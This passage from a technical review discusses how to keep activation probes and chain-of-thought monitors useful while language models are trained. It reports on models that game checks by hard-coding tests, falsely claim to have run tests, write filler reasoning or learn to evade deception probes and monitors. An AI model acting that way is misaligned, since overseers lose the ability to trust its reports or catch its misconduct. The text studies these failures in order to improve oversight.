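These gains are consistent with the definition of cost, which compares the best possible models. The networks could represent every state, since they learned to do so perfectly with supervised training, but they often didn't learn to from the reward alone. The state loss gave them a much more direct signal about something the task required. A harmfulness penalty might help in the same way if the model is learning to refuse harmful requests, but probably not if it is learning algebra.

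Losses that don't need the true state were less reliable. On two tasks, one with two states and one with three, predicting the current symbol added nothing and could lower the reward. Allchin also gave the network an extra symbol at each step, which revealed the state 10% of the time and was otherwise random. At k = 5, the reward was 0.93 when the network also had to predict this symbol and 0.90 when it only saw it, so most of the improvement over ordinary training came from the extra information. The prediction loss helped more on sequences longer than those in training, where it raised the reward from 0.61 to 0.80.

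A readable state didn't guarantee good performance either. In a task where the sequence had to end in 1000, a probe for the state was 62 percentage points more accurate than guessing, but the network earned only 41% of the best possible reward.

### The cost of readable reasoning

Developers face a similar trade-off with the chain of thought, the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. The monitor for a chain of thought is usually another language model that reads the text, so the results don't directly predict what happens to an activation probe. But this research measures drawbacks that the probe experiments mostly leave out, such as longer answers and using a smaller model.

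In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) first trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to write shorter reasoning. This saved tokens but removed steps that a monitor needs. They then tried to restore those steps with an extra round of reinforcement learning, which gives a higher reward when the reasoning helps to predict the particular answer that follows. The reward compares the answer's probability given its own reasoning with its average probability given the reasoning from several attempts at the same question. If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, the reward is log 2, or 0.69, before division by the answer's length.

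A separate limit keeps the model's answers close to those the original model would give after the same reasoning. Without it, the model could earn the reward by using words in its reasoning to mean something other than what they normally mean.

A language model judge rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and clarity. The table shows how much of the drop in rating the extra training reversed and how much of the reduction in tokens remained.

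| Test questions | Average rating before and after shortening | Loss recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.794 → 3.480 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 3.958 → 3.872 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 3.869 → 3.628 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

On the science questions, giving up about a fifth of the token savings recovered more than half of the lost rating. The mathematics result is much weaker. Sending 27.5% of questions to the original model and the rest to the shortened one would recover about 27.5% of the loss, slightly more than the extra training did, for roughly the same number of tokens.

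These ratings were all high to begin with, so even the science rating rose by only 0.18 on the four-point scale. Anwar and colleagues report that the extra training kept or improved accuracy on MMLU-Pro and AIME, so the main downside there was token use. They also applied the method to models without shortened reasoning and found that both activation probes and monitors that read the text became better at predicting unsafe behaviour.

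Training data also affects readability. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small reasoning models with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. They planted hints in questions and used a monitor to detect from the reasoning whether a hint had influenced the answer. The score is the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches times the share of other answers that it clears, so 80% on both gives 0.64.

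Training on mathematics, code, science and instruction following together raised the score by up to 0.15 in the first 300 steps, compared with 0.06 for science alone. Picking the best checkpoint from a noisy run exaggerates such gains, but it does so for every dataset. A final stage of 600 steps on instruction following gave the highest scores, 0.639 for Qwen3-4B and 0.566 for the smaller DeepSeek model. Those models trained for 1,200 steps in total, compared with 800 for the others, so they also used more computation.

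Readability and ability didn't reliably rise together. Xiong and colleagues found that they were positively correlated in some subjects and negatively correlated in others, and that the pattern differed between the two models. Training only on instruction following improved monitoring but didn't produce the general gain in ability that most other datasets did. A developer who spends a fixed training budget this way gives up that gain.

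In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI uses "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up by choosing a model that is easier to monitor. A developer can run a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a large model that reasons little. OpenAI found that the smaller model was easier to monitor and could be only slightly less capable, but used more computation per answer. The models compared differed in pretraining compute by a factor of up to about 100. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one medium-sized model departed clearly from the trend.

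Longer reasoning isn't always more informative. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI researchers rewarded a model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. The model became harder to monitor mainly because it wrote much less. But it kept getting harder to monitor after the length levelled off, and some of its reasoning consisted only of filler words.

The paper also describes a case where the model's reasoning is of little use to monitors because the bad behaviour doesn't require any. When a tool failed, a model could simply claim to have finished the task, and monitors missed some of these lies. Similarly, Dingeto's lists of recent words may have faded because the model had little use for them.

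### Computation, labels and refits

Once training is over, reading an activation with a linear probe adds almost no computation, whereas a readable chain of thought requires the model to generate tokens every time it answers. For a 7-billion-parameter model, generating one token takes about 14 billion arithmetic operations, while applying a linear probe to an activation of 3,584 numbers takes about 7,000.

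Most of a readability penalty's computing cost comes from running the reference texts during training. The added share of computation is roughly (constructed):

(reference tokens / task tokens) × (probe's layer / number of layers)

If the reference batch has a tenth as many tokens as the task batch and the probe reads layer 16 of 32, training takes about 5% more computation. Applying the penalty every tenth step reduces this to 0.5%, but Dingeto's results suggest it may also lose much of the protection.

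Memory can be a larger problem. Gradient projection needs separate gradients for the task and for readability. In full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model, the extra gradient takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number. With low-rank adapters it is far smaller, since only the adapters have gradients. A frozen copy of the model also takes 14 gigabytes, and it has to process every text it scores.

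Refitting a linear probe is quick, but the developer has to run the reference examples through the current model each time. In the Waterbirds experiments, this meant processing 128 images every 100 steps, or about 1.3 images per step. Refitting too rarely can reduce accuracy. With the product penalty at the last layer, recomputing the background direction every 50 steps raised accuracy from about 85% to 95%. With an interval of 5,000 steps, the background regained its influence between updates, and accuracy dropped sharply at some updates.

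Labels are likely to cost more than computation for some concepts. A hundred examples per class may be enough to fit a harmfulness probe, but testing it at a strict threshold takes many more. If the false alarm rate is 1%, a test on 100 harmless examples will produce one false alarm on average, which is too few to estimate the rate reliably. With 1,000 examples, the average is ten, with a standard deviation of about three. It is easy to collect that many harmless requests, but harder to collect honest statements and lies for which the model's beliefs have been verified, and the developer may have to verify those beliefs again as training proceeds.

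Language models can do some of the labelling. Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Every positive training image showed a chest drain, the usual treatment, so the classifier could learn to look for the drain instead. Accuracy on the worst group was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with balanced data.

A language model then examined 120 features from a sparse autoencoder and picked out those that seemed to represent drains or other misleading cues. Penalising reliance on the directions derived from these features matched or exceeded the balanced result in several cases. The researchers computed the directions from 600 images without using drain labels directly. But they had used drain labels, which came from an automatic detector, to balance those images and to choose the settings, so the method saved fewer labels than it first appears.

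### Does the probe catch anything that an output check misses?

Keeping a probe predictive is not worth even a small cost if a simpler check works as well. In a small experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B was trained on arithmetic by reinforcement learning with a faulty answer checker. The checker accepted both the correct answer and the number obtained by treating every minus sign as a plus. The prompt included this wrong number as a hint, along with an example of copying it. Within about five training steps, the model stopped calculating and copied the hint every time.

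A linear probe distinguished copied answers from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.998, but comparing the answer with the hint caught every copied answer without using activations. Before the model started its answer, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe's AUROC was only 0.565.

A second version of the checker also required four lines of working, in the hope that the model would learn to disguise the copying. Instead, the model learned to calculate correctly, and its accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The experiment used one small model and ran each version once, so larger models may well find disguised shortcuts. Regardless of the model, though, a probe has little to add where a program can check the answer fully.

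Many tasks have no such program. OpenAI found that monitors given only a model's actions and final answers did far worse than monitors also given its reasoning, so outputs often leave out information that a monitor needs. Activations may supply some of it, since Tsatsos's probes outperformed a classifier given only the prompt's text.

A developer deciding how much to give up for readability should count the cases that only the probe catches. Suppose an output check catches 90 of 100 harmful answers and the probe catches 80, 76 of which the output check also catches. The probe then adds four. If training reduces the probe's total to 76, the developer could lose none, some or all of those four, depending on which answers the probe now misses.

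The AUROC over all examples doesn't show whether the probe got worse on examples an output check would catch or on ones it would miss. A penalty that weights every example equally doesn't separate these cases either. A developer who already has an output check should put the examples it misses in their own group in the reference set, with a separate error and tolerance. The probe can then get worse on the other examples with little loss of safety, which leaves more room to improve task performance.

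A probe may be worth keeping even when it adds no detections, because it takes so little compute to run. It can screen every conversation and send only the suspicious ones to a slower monitor that uses more compute. In that role it needs high recall above all, since the second monitor can correct false alarms but never receives the conversations that the probe fails to flag.

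## Can a probe still be trusted after training has protected it?

A readability penalty adds a probe's accuracy on a set of reference texts to the training objective. We should therefore expect a high AUROC on similar texts after training, so it is weak evidence about anything else. The model could keep the penalty low by preserving a signal that the probe reads but later layers no longer use. It could also keep the concept readable on the reference texts while representing it differently in new cases.

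### A signal that only the probe uses

The penalty depends on an activation h only through the score s = w · h + b, not on how later layers use h. The slope g, which measures how much an output relies on a concept, can therefore fall to zero without changing the penalty.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, both +1 when the model states something it believes to be false and −1 when it states something it believes. The probe reads the first number, while the later layers use the sum of the two to decide whether to add a caveat. Training could make the later layers use twice the second number instead. The model's behaviour and the probe's AUROC would stay the same. But if the model then learned a new kind of lie that set the second number to +1 and left the first at −1, the later layers would respond to the lie and the probe would miss it.

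A signal that the model doesn't use can still be good for monitoring. Goodfire points out that models' activations carry signals about hallucinations that the models don't appear to use properly, and its reward probes depend on such signals. The concern is that an unused signal may not stay accurate. Errors in a signal that later layers rely on tend to raise the task loss, so ordinary training corrects them. If only the probe reads the signal, the penalty is the only thing correcting errors, and it does so only on the reference texts. Dingeto's lists of recent words lost most of their added readability within 250 steps after the heads were removed.

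Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't specifically reward splitting a signal like this. But an activation with thousands of numbers has plenty of room for a second copy, and the split would not increase the penalty.

### A deception probe that passes its own test

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) describes probes fitted to simple datasets that aren't meant to be realistic. In one dataset, a prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and a matching prompt tells it to be dishonest. The probe learns to distinguish the two cases.

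In a hypothetical case, a developer protects such a probe while training a coding agent with reinforcement learning. The reward depends on whether users accept the work, and the agent learns to claim that it ran tests when it didn't. Every lie in the reference set follows an instruction to be dishonest, so the agent can keep the penalty at zero by using the probe's direction to represent whether the prompt asks for dishonesty. Nobody told the agent to lie about the tests, so the probe scores those lies like honest statements.

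Suppose the alarm threshold flags 80% of the reference lies and 1% of honest statements. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the AUROC is about 0.99. If only 5% of the agent's lies resemble the reference lies, and the rest are flagged as rarely as honest statements, the monitor catches about 5% of the agent's lies (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.01).

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al.) reports a related failure without any readability penalty. The models wrote Python functions and could see the test case used to grade them. Because length was penalised, hard-coding the expected answer earned the most reward. As the models learned to do this, the AUROC of general deception probes on the hard-coded solutions fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, a range that covers probes fitted before and after training. A new probe fitted to examples of hard-coding reached 1.00,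 so the behaviour was still readable, but not along the direction found from the general examples.

The models also endorsed hard-coding as acceptable more often, in 45–65% of responses, up from 10–40%, so part of the drop may have occurred because they no longer treated it as dishonest. A penalty computed on the general deception examples would not have directly affected either change.

### Probes kept out of training

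A developer can check the protected probe against a second probe that plays no part in training. The developer fits the second probe beforehand, on texts from a different source and preferably at a different layer, and doesn't use it to choose λ or any other setting. After training, the developer tests the second probe unchanged, then refits it on its original texts and tests it again, comparing both results with those from a run without the penalty.

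If the second probe fails but works again after refitting, it has probably just drifted. If it is still much worse after refitting than in the run without the penalty, while the protected probe still looks accurate, the penalty has preserved something narrower than the concept.

Adding a second probe helps only if it catches lies the first one misses. If each probe misses 20% of lies and their errors are independent, both miss only 4%, but if their errors overlap, both can miss as much as 20%. Using a different layer or kind of classifier doesn't guarantee independence. Two probes trained on lies the model was instructed to tell may both miss lies it tells without instruction, so the source of the training texts probably matters more than the design of the probe.

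### Labels from the model's new outputs

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, distinguishes two settings for lie detection. An on-policy test applies the detector to text the model generated itself, while an off-policy test applies it to an answer that someone else specified, even one the model would rarely give. According to *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, earlier work on detecting falsehoods generally used human-written responses and didn't cover agents that work over many turns.

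The developer can check the coding agent's claims about running tests against the log of executed commands, without asking the model. The agent's command history is in its context, which is good evidence that a false claim is a lie rather than a mistake.

To find the lies a probe misses, the developer also has to check unflagged outputs. A random sample can reveal them, but it has to be large when lies are rare. If a sample of 1,000 contains no lies, the true rate among unflagged outputs could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 3,000 missed lies per million.

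*No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* warns that models trained in different ways may write at different lengths or in different styles and languages, and that these differences can affect a probe's score. A high score on new outputs is therefore hard to interpret without scores from harmless models or outputs for comparison. For the coding agent, the best comparison is with truthful reports by the same model on similar tasks.

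Labelling is easier when a model has a known secret. FAR.AI trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question, and to deny having any hidden goal unless someone gave a password. A developer could train a model like this further with a readability penalty, then test whether the protected probe flags the denials. The caution from Cooney and colleagues still applies, because a model trained to deny a goal may not believe it has one.

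The tests should also cover subjects and languages missing from the reference set, and prompts that contain cues from the training data, since emergent misalignment may show up only when such cues appear.

### What stored texts leave untested

Much of the published evidence comes from running the same stored texts through a model before and after training. Fel and colleagues did this with puzzle attempts, and Libon and colleagues fitted their new probes to stored answers. Keeping the texts fixed is useful because it isolates changes in the activations.

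Re-encoding stored texts can mislead if the researcher chooses the wrong ones. The collection may include lies that the trained model would never tell and omit the ones it now tells. The re-encoding itself is harmless, since a model's activations depend on the text and not on who wrote it.

In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for writing harmful answers that a probe failed to detect. When they ran identical answers through the original and trained models, only about 30% of the evasion remained. The rest must have come from changes in what the models wrote, which a test on stored texts can't detect. A readability penalty doesn't reward evasion, so the proportion would be different there, but a developer who tests only on stored texts can't estimate it.

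Taufeeque and colleagues describe models that learned to write evasive text when a probe's score lowered the reward. Some presented hard-coding as sound engineering or filled the context with noise, while others hard-coded the graded answer and then openly admitted it. The probe gave such responses low scores even when the original model processed them, and by the end of training they often scored lower than honest ones.

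Stored texts are much better evidence for a probe that reads users' requests, since the model doesn't write those.

FAR.AI suggests how a developer might use a fixed text to test new behavior. After the model finishes a task, the developer asks it whether it answered everything as the user would expect if they had full information. The developer then inserts "yes" as the model's reply and checks whether the detector flags it as a lie. The reply is always the same, but whether it is true depends on what the model has just done. FAR.AI leaves open whether off-policy detectors of this kind are practical.

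### Does the signal still affect behaviour?

None of the tests so far can tell whether the model still uses the signal. For that, the developer has to change the signal and measure what happens to the output. The smallest change that moves a linear probe's score from s to a chosen value s′ is:

h′ = h + [(s′ − s) / ‖w‖²] w

With w = (2, −1), b = −1 and h = (3, 1), the score is 4. To lower it to −2, the developer adds (−6/5)(2, −1), which gives h′ = (0.6, 2.2). The later layers then use h′ in place of h.

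Suppose the coding agent has falsely claimed to have run the tests, and the user asks whether it is sure. In the original model, lowering the deception score to an honest level might reduce the probability of a confession from 0.40 to 0.15. If the same change in the trained model reduces it only from 0.40 to 0.39, and random changes of the same length have about the same effect, confessing no longer depends on the signal in this case.

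A negative result does not prove that the model ignores the signal, because the model may hold a second copy that takes over, or may use the signal for some other output. A positive result can also mislead, because a large enough change produces activations that the model would never compute itself, which may be enough to shift the output. The developer should keep the changes within the normal range of scores and run the same test on the original model. Emneby and colleagues' work on regularisation is relevant because a badly fitted probe may never have read a direction that the model uses.

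The closest published example comes from unlearning, which aims to make a model forget dangerous material. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento sobre* (2026) reports a study by Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap in Anthropic's fellowship programme. They examined 23 public models from which other developers had tried to remove knowledge useful for cyberattacks. On a standard test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, the models' accuracy had fallen towards chance. But when Shone and Dunlap compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the possible answers, 14 of the 23 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions the original model had got right.

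In some of these models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought the lost answers back, while restoring random neurons had almost no effect. The comparison with random neurons makes this result convincing, and a test of a protected probe needs the same control. In unlearning, a standard test missed information that the model still had, whereas a standard test of a protected probe could make the opposite error and detect a signal that the model no longer uses. Dingeto's AUROCs for protected words don't rule this out, because they measure how well new probes can read the words, not whether Pythia uses them.

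### The "most forbidden technique"

There is a wider dispute about whether developers should use interpretability in training at all. In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz nicknamed the practice "the most forbidden technique". He argues that developers should train a model on its final output, not on what tools reveal about how it reached that output. If a developer penalises bad thoughts that a tool detects, the model can learn to have the same thoughts in a form that the tool misses. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* argues more generally that optimisation pressure on a technique eventually degrades it.

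The argument holds even if some probes keep working. If training on behaviour goes wrong, a developer can still check the model's written reasoning and then its activations, but if training on activations goes wrong, there may be nothing left to check. The developer would then be unable to tell from a lack of warnings whether the problem was gone or only hidden. Supporters of the rule also worry that a company may keep using a technique it finds useful until someone proves that the technique hides misconduct, when the company should have to prove that it doesn't.

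Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defended research on such methods in February 2026. He argues that all alignment training optimizes some imperfect measure of what developers want, and he sees no reason in principle to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on activations. Which measure becomes unreliable when optimized is an empirical question. Activations may also help with goals that are hard to specify from outputs, such as getting a model to behave well for the right reasons and not only because it knows it is being watched. He also doubts that there is much to protect yet, since he doesn't trust any current lie detector.

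Nanda is more worried about probes that developers refit regularly, for example every 100 steps. After training against a frozen probe, a developer can probably fit a new one. He expects repeated refitting to push the model towards representations that no probe of that kind can read, although he admits it would probably also make the training more effective. One reader objected that if refitting worked after the first round, it should be no riskier in the next. Nanda replied that each round adds pressure against being readable at all. The results of Fel and colleagues support this in small models, where frequent deletion produced a nonlinear representation, but not yet in language models, which a new linear probe could still read after 50 updates.

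Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) accepts the warning for language models but defends such training for a different design. People feel bad when they believe a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward must respond to something inside a learned model of the world. Byrnes argues that this works because the brain stores and updates beliefs and desires separately. The reward changes what a person wants but doesn't directly change the beliefs that triggered it, so no gradient pushes those beliefs into a form the reward can't detect.

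Byrnes says that language models lack this separation. The nearest equivalent may be to train only the layers above the probe, which leaves the probe's scores on any given text unchanged. Byrnes later added that even his design can fail indirectly, because if a plan that deceives without setting off the alarm occurs by chance, the reward will reinforce it.

In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, goes much further and proposes using interpretability to inspect what a model would learn from each example and keep only the intended part. For example, a text that solves arithmetic problems in pirate slang teaches both, and the developer might want only the arithmetic. McGrath concedes that backpropagating through a probe in the obvious way teaches the model to fool it. He says that projecting the pirate directions out of the gradient also fails,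 because the model finds another way to learn what the data rewards. He argues for methods that avoid fighting gradient descent, and gives the frozen-copy rewards for hallucinations as an example that has held up over billions of tokens of training.

A commenter on *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* argued that selecting parts of a gradient is safe only if the developer can correctly interpret all of them. Otherwise, the commenter said, the training pressure moves into the parts that nobody understands. In his essay, McGrath also says that perhaps the hardest problem is that components change meaning during training. He suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another to preserve an independent check.

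### Four conditions for training on activations

A literature review posted on the forum LessWrong in July 2026 argues that training on a model's internals is reasonable under some conditions, and that only methods that violate those conditions deserve the "forbidden" label. The evidence it assembles supports four conditions, and a readability penalty fares differently on each.

| Condition | Training to lower a probe's score | Training to keep a probe accurate |
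|---|---|---|
| No gradient passes through the probe to the activations | Met by a detached score | Broken, but the gradient favours correct labels |
| The penalties are strong enough to make honest behaviour win | Needs tuning | Doesn't apply, since the penalty doesn't reward honesty |
| The model can easily find an honest way to do well | Depends on the task | Needs a readable model that also does the task well |
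| Independent measures stay out of training | Essential | Essential |

The first condition is based on the difference between attached and detached scores, and the damage that Fel and colleagues found with attached scores supports it. But the condition is too broad as a rule about readability, because the gradient's direction matters as well as its path.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that a stronger KL anchor and a larger penalty on the probe's score made honest behaviour much more likely. In all four models they studied, strong enough settings produced honest models that passed as many tests as models with no incentive to cheat. Results from Kaczér and colleagues limit how widely this applies, because they show that an anchor can also block learning. A larger readability penalty does not encourage honesty in the same way, since a model can lie constantly and remain perfectly readable.

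The third condition may explain why studies disagree. A model that hallucinates can easily learn to state what it knows and admit ignorance otherwise, which may be why the frozen-copy method worked so well. In Gupta and Jenner's experiment, training rewarded the very behaviour the probe was meant to catch, so no honest option could score well. A developer often can't tell in advance which of these two cases a new task resembles.

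The fourth condition is the hardest to verify because two measures may look unrelated on current examples and still fail together under training. According to the review, researchers are still working out how to measure this.

### Which objections apply to protecting a probe?

The objection that a model will learn to hide a concept applies mainly to training that lowers a probe's score. With a readability penalty, hiding a reference lie increases the loss. Refitting the probe, which worried Nanda, helps here because each refit rewards the model for being readable by the best current probe. A reader of Byrnes's post suggested a similar method, adding the accuracy of a continually rebuilt probe to the training objective so that the model gains nothing by moving the concept. This argument applies only to the reference texts. If another part of training, such as an easily fooled human rater,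 rewards undetected lies, the penalty doesn't stop the model from telling new lies that the probe can't detect.

Mowshowitz's concern about losing an independent test fully applies here, because once the probe's accuracy is part of the objective, it is no longer independent evidence that training went well. McGrath's reply, to train with some tools and test with others, is good as long as the two sets don't miss the same problems. The developer also has to leave some deception probes unprotected to use them for testing.

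Developers can also spoil a held-out test by repeatedly using it to choose between training runs, even if it is never part of the loss. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* argues that the harm comes from repeated rounds of training and selection, and that acting on an interpretability tool once would be much safer. Suppose a useless penalty has a 5% chance of passing a held-out test by luck. If a developer tries 20 settings and keeps any that passes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the runs are independent. Developers can avoid this by tuning on one set of held-out probes and using another only once, at the end.

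A further objection is that a protected probe may give false confidence even if it works. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that a signal from inside a model won't persuade enough people to take strong action unless it leads to behaviour they can understand. A developer can meet this objection when the probe flags suspicious outputs, by checking the logs. But if the coding agent's probe flags nothing, only the random sample of unflagged outputs can show whether it missed anything.
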